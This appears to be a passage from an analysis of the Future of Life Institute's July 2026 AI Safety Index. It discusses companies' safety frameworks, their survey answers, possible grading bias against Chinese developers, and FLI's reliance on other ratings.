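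FLI also noted that Meta's public statements put more emphasis on catastrophic risks after its leadership changed in 2025. Before joining as chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang co-wrote a paper warning that AI could help "rogue actors" make biological weapons. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of such fears, left that November, and FLI removed his statements from Meta's record. Some of Meta's improvement may therefore be due to who speaks for it.

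Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics," and FLI considered Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies. Z.ai's chief executive, by contrast, was the only company chief executive to have signed FLI's statement against building superintelligence.

Meta's political record still counted against it. It had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act and sought exemptions for open-source systems. Groups affiliated with Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act, and a trade association it belongs to opposed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, though OpenAI had opposed an earlier one in California.

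Meta leads partly because its rivals' grades fell. DeepSeek dropped from C- to D-, and its entry on extreme risks contained no information newer than the previous edition. FLI had praised DeepSeek's employees in December 2025 for speaking more openly about such risks.

### Safety frameworks

Meta's grade for Safety Frameworks was D+ in both 2025 editions and rose to C- in July 2026, after Meta published a new version of its framework in April. The Future of Life Institute describes three risk levels in it:

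- Moderate or lower: the model could not substantially contribute to a scenario that leads to catastrophe.
- High: releasing the model could substantially contribute to one.
- Critical: releasing the model could uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk, or developing it further could already contribute to one.

For cyber risk, Meta ties these levels partly to test scores. A model that does poorly on a simpler set of hacking challenges counts as moderate or lower, while one that does well moves on to harder tests. The framework gives no such scores for chemical and biological risk, so outsiders can't check how far above the threshold Muse Spark was when Meta rated it high.

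Reviewers praised the framework's "strong threat modeling," meaning its analysis of how a model could lead to a disaster. They criticized its undisclosed thresholds and weak coverage of chemical and biological risk. One reviewer said the framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk." It covers only catastrophes that would be impossible without general-purpose AI, which may exclude harms that AI merely makes easier.

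The reviewers also objected that Meta's board has no power over releases. The chief AI officer, or a director who reports to him, makes those decisions, and Meta's framework describes no audit. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute had already called Meta's decision-making unclear and its threshold for safeguards too high.

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have not published a framework for reviewers to assess. The three Chinese companies have signed domestic commitments that include taking "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects, but one reviewer dismissed such pledges as "generic." DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

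Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to release a model if they can't keep its risks below them. Neither has published its thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether it has kept the promise.

The closed labs have thresholds, but mostly describe them in words instead of numbers. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and Google DeepMind's framework doesn't identify who can stop a release. All three leading labs and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause development if the risks become too great. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

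Anthropic has promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether those procedures kept its models safe. The Illinois law similarly requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks.

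## How have the companies responded, and are the grades fair to them?

Z.ai is the only open-weight developer that has answered FLI's survey in every edition since July 2025. Meta answered in July 2026 after skipping both 2025 surveys. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have never answered.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
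| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | No | No |
| Mistral | – | – | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also sent out a longer survey in 2024. xAI probably answered that one too, because FLI describes the company's silence in 2026 as its first "since the first edition."

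Answering FLI's questions takes little effort, since most are multiple choice and companies can skip any of them. FLI asks companies not to include confidential information, and it publishes the answers in full after grading.

### What Z.ai and Meta told FLI

Z.ai described more safety work in its answers for July 2026 than in its public documents. It said it had a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks and filtering harmful content. It also claimed to have all five emergency measures on FLI's list, including a live drill in the past year and the ability to return to an older model worldwide within 12 hours. The rollback works only on Z.ai's own service, not on downloaded copies of GLM-5.

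Z.ai also said it had an internal plan for keeping future, more general AI under control. It hadn't published the plan because the field was changing quickly and solutions were still uncertain. It reported no changes on whistleblowing since the previous year.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had fine-tuned their models to excel at dangerous tasks before release. This test is especially relevant to open weights because it shows what a malicious user with the weights might achieve. Z.ai said it had done this for deception and autonomy, but not for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. OpenAI had not done it for GPT-5.5, explaining that it doesn't release that model's weights. It had done it for its open gpt-oss models, in biology and cybersecurity, and published the results.

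FLI seems to have used Z.ai's answers inconsistently. The grading sheet includes Z.ai's admission that it commissioned no outside tests before release, but it lists "Not Mentioned" for Z.ai on deception and elicitation, despite the company's answer about fine-tuning. Z.ai also reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. The sheet on incident reporting omits that answer but includes OpenAI's answer to the same question, which was that it has no such policy.

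These omissions may not have changed any grades. Reviewers also received the survey answers, and Z.ai gave no methods or results for its fine-tuning tests. But a reviewer who relied on the sheets alone would have seen Z.ai's worst answer and missed two of its better ones.

It is also somewhat unclear which model Z.ai meant when it said it had commissioned no outside tests. FLI applied the answer to GLM-5, but the survey listed GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's frontier model. The list was probably out of date, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered about newer models than those listed for them.

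Meta told FLI that it has a whistleblowing policy, which all staff can read but the public can't. It was also developing a way for employees to report breaches of its safety framework, anonymously if they wished. Those reports would ultimately go to an internal governance body, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer is one of the people who can approve a release, so he could receive complaints about his own decisions. But Meta said its whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers without asking for permission.

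On the form, Meta described its safety framework as "substantially implemented" but didn't provide the requested list of parts it had yet to carry out. When asked for a plan to control future AI, it linked to the same framework. Reviewers gave both Meta and Z.ai an F for Existential Safety.

### Did the companies follow FLI's advice?

The Future of Life Institute gave each company a list of recommendations in December 2025. The table compares some of these recommendations with the evidence from July 2026.

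| Company | Advice in December 2025 | Evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Answer the survey | Answered |
| Meta | Improve risk assessments | Published a detailed report on Muse Spark |
| Meta | Be more cautious about releasing weights | Kept its new flagship closed |
| Meta | Sign the EU code of practice | Declined |
| Z.ai | Publish its safety framework | Not published |
| Z.ai | Publish a whistleblowing policy | None found |
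| DeepSeek | Publish system cards and basic evaluations | No dangerous capability tests found for V4 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Answer the survey | No answer |

Meta followed much of the advice, but it had other reasons to do so. Its AI leadership had changed, and a closed flagship model may have suited its business better. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU. Meta's answer to the survey is the change most directly connected to the Index, since the survey exists only for the Index.

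Z.ai's record suggests that the Index has limited influence even on a company that cooperates with it. In three consecutive editions, FLI has advised Z.ai to publish a safety framework, but Z.ai has not done so.

### Are the grades biased against Chinese companies?

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute called its method "rather Western-centric" and said it might lower the scores of Zhipu and DeepSeek. The Index rewards companies for regulating themselves and sharing information, and FLI said both norms were far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China already regulated generative AI, so companies there had less reason to write their own rules. FLI also said language barriers might have affected its reading of Chinese documents.

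FLI later tried to correct for this. By December 2025 the panel included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The grading sheets also came with summaries of Chinese regulation, which separate five kinds of documents:

- National laws and rules are binding. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.
- Local regulations are also binding, but mostly promote the industry and create few new prohibitions.
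- Technical standards are voluntary on paper. In practice companies often have to follow them, because regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules.
- Draft rules have no legal force, but companies may adapt to them early.
- Policy guidance has no legal force either, though ignoring it can cost a company subsidies or political support.

The Future of Life Institute told reviewers that it wasn't obvious whether an American company is more likely to keep a voluntary promise than a Chinese company is to follow a draft law, and left that judgment to them.

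In December 2025, reviewers commended China's binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents. The Future of Life Institute said these requirements gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. It also credited Alibaba with helping to write the national labeling standard.

But those rules don't cover the tests that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were missing. According to the Future of Life Institute, no national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or defines how to assess them. The incident rules mainly concern unlawful content. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but its regulation doesn't apply to these three companies, which are based elsewhere. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but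 the evaluation it requires covers only cyber risks. National guidance calls for regular testing for loss of control, but isn't binding.

Chinese regulation explains some missing policies better than it explains missing tests. A company that reports incidents to the state may see little need for a voluntary reporting policy. But the law doesn't require companies to test for biological risk, so they can't cite it as a substitute for their own tests.

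The contrast with the US has also weakened since 2025, when FLI could say that the US had no comparable regulation. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so some of what American companies disclose is no longer voluntary.

Bias could still affect the Information Sharing grades. Two of that domain's ten indicators are reporting to the G7 and signing the EU code of practice. FLI marks the three Chinese companies as having made no G7 submission and notes that they aren't based in a G7 country. But if indicators and domains are weighted equally, an A instead of an F on both indicators would add only 0.13 points to a company's overall score. Z.ai trailed Google DeepMind by 1.13 points.

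Nationality can't explain the whole ranking either. Mistral, a French company, scored lowest, and xAI, an American one, also failed. Z.ai scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek, although both operate under the same national laws.

FLI's advice to the Chinese companies is less careful than its summaries of Chinese law. In July 2026 it gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba the same three recommendations, word for word, and told each to move beyond "passive deference to regulation." Yet in the same table it praised Z.ai for building some proactive safety research into its products.

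### Does FLI reward support for its own campaigns?

FLI campaigns on AI policy, and two of the Information Sharing indicators measure cooperation with FLI itself. They cover whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence.

The grading sheet describes the statement as an open letter from a broad coalition and doesn't mention FLI's role in it. Elsewhere in the same report, FLI calls it "the FLI's superintelligence statement." Reviewers probably knew of the connection, but FLI should have disclosed it in the indicator's definition.

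The survey indicator is easier to defend, since the answers give the public information it wouldn't otherwise have. Endorsing the statement, by contrast, is a policy position, and a company could test its models thoroughly and still oppose a ban.

The statement indicator mostly helps Z.ai, whose chief executive signed. FLI found between four and six signatories each at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of them in corporate leadership, and no signatories at the other five companies. With even weighting, the survey and the statement together could raise a company's overall score by up to 0.13 points. That is enough to matter when comparing Z.ai with Alibaba, which were 0.01 points apart in July 2026, but far too little to explain the leading labs' advantage.

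FLI's priorities have a larger influence through the Existential Safety domain, which makes up a sixth of every overall grade. FLI says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this subject. But leaving it out would not have helped the open-weight developers catch up. In December 2025, it would have widened the gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic, raising DeepSeek's average from 1.02 to 1.22 and that of Anthropic, which got only a D in the domain, from 2.67 to nearly 3.0.

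### Does silence hide good practice?

Whistleblowing policies show that a company can have more safeguards than the public can see. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) scored these policies from 0 to 10 in July 2026. Google DeepMind got 5.6, close to Anthropic's 5.7, and FLI listed only the company survey as the source for DeepMind's score. Meta got 4.7, based on the survey and a published harassment policy. Without their survey answers, both companies would have scored much lower for the same internal rules.

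DeepSeek, which didn't answer, got 0. Its employees may have protections that FLI doesn't know about. The company may also be less free to speak than its competitors, since FLI's evidence includes a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. FLI's evidence includes no similar explanation for Alibaba or Mistral.

But a policy a company describes in a survey may not work in practice. Reviewers said Meta's reasonable policy conflicted with its conduct, because Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Z.ai's emergency drills are equally hard to check from outside.

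The best reason to mark silent companies down is that outsiders can't rely on work they know nothing about. This applies especially to open-weight models. A hospital or software company that runs DeepSeek's V4 on its own machines has to decide which safeguards to add, and DeepSeek's unpublished test results don't help it decide.

This argument doesn't fully support FLI's grading scale, because the definition of an F in Risk Assessment also includes "serious harm uncontrolled," which missing documents can't prove. An F for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral is better read as a lack of evidence that the company's models are safe than as proof that the models are dangerous.

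### Are other ratings independent evidence?

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, publishes its own ratings of companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) draws on SaferAI's work, so agreement between their ratings is not independent confirmation. In July 2025, FLI imported SaferAI's assessment into its Safety Frameworks domain. In 2026, it used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence but left the scoring to its own panel. The two can therefore disagree about how good a framework is, but an error in SaferAI's evidence could affect both.

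The overlap matters less for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral than for Meta. Anyone can confirm that a company hasn't published a framework, but grading Meta's framework requires judgments about its thresholds, safeguards and oversight.

Other domains also draw on outside work. For Existential Safety, the Future of Life Institute used a list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. That list was last updated in September 2025 and didn't cover every company in the Index, so the institute added newer papers and the missing companies.

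Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, is more separate from FLI's index. FLI cites the 2023 and 2024 editions as related work but doesn't list the Transparency Index among the assessments it incorporates, though the same Stanford center produces two of the benchmarks FLI uses for Current Harms. The two indexes also measure different things. A developer could document a model thoroughly and still have no plan for what to do if it proved dangerous.
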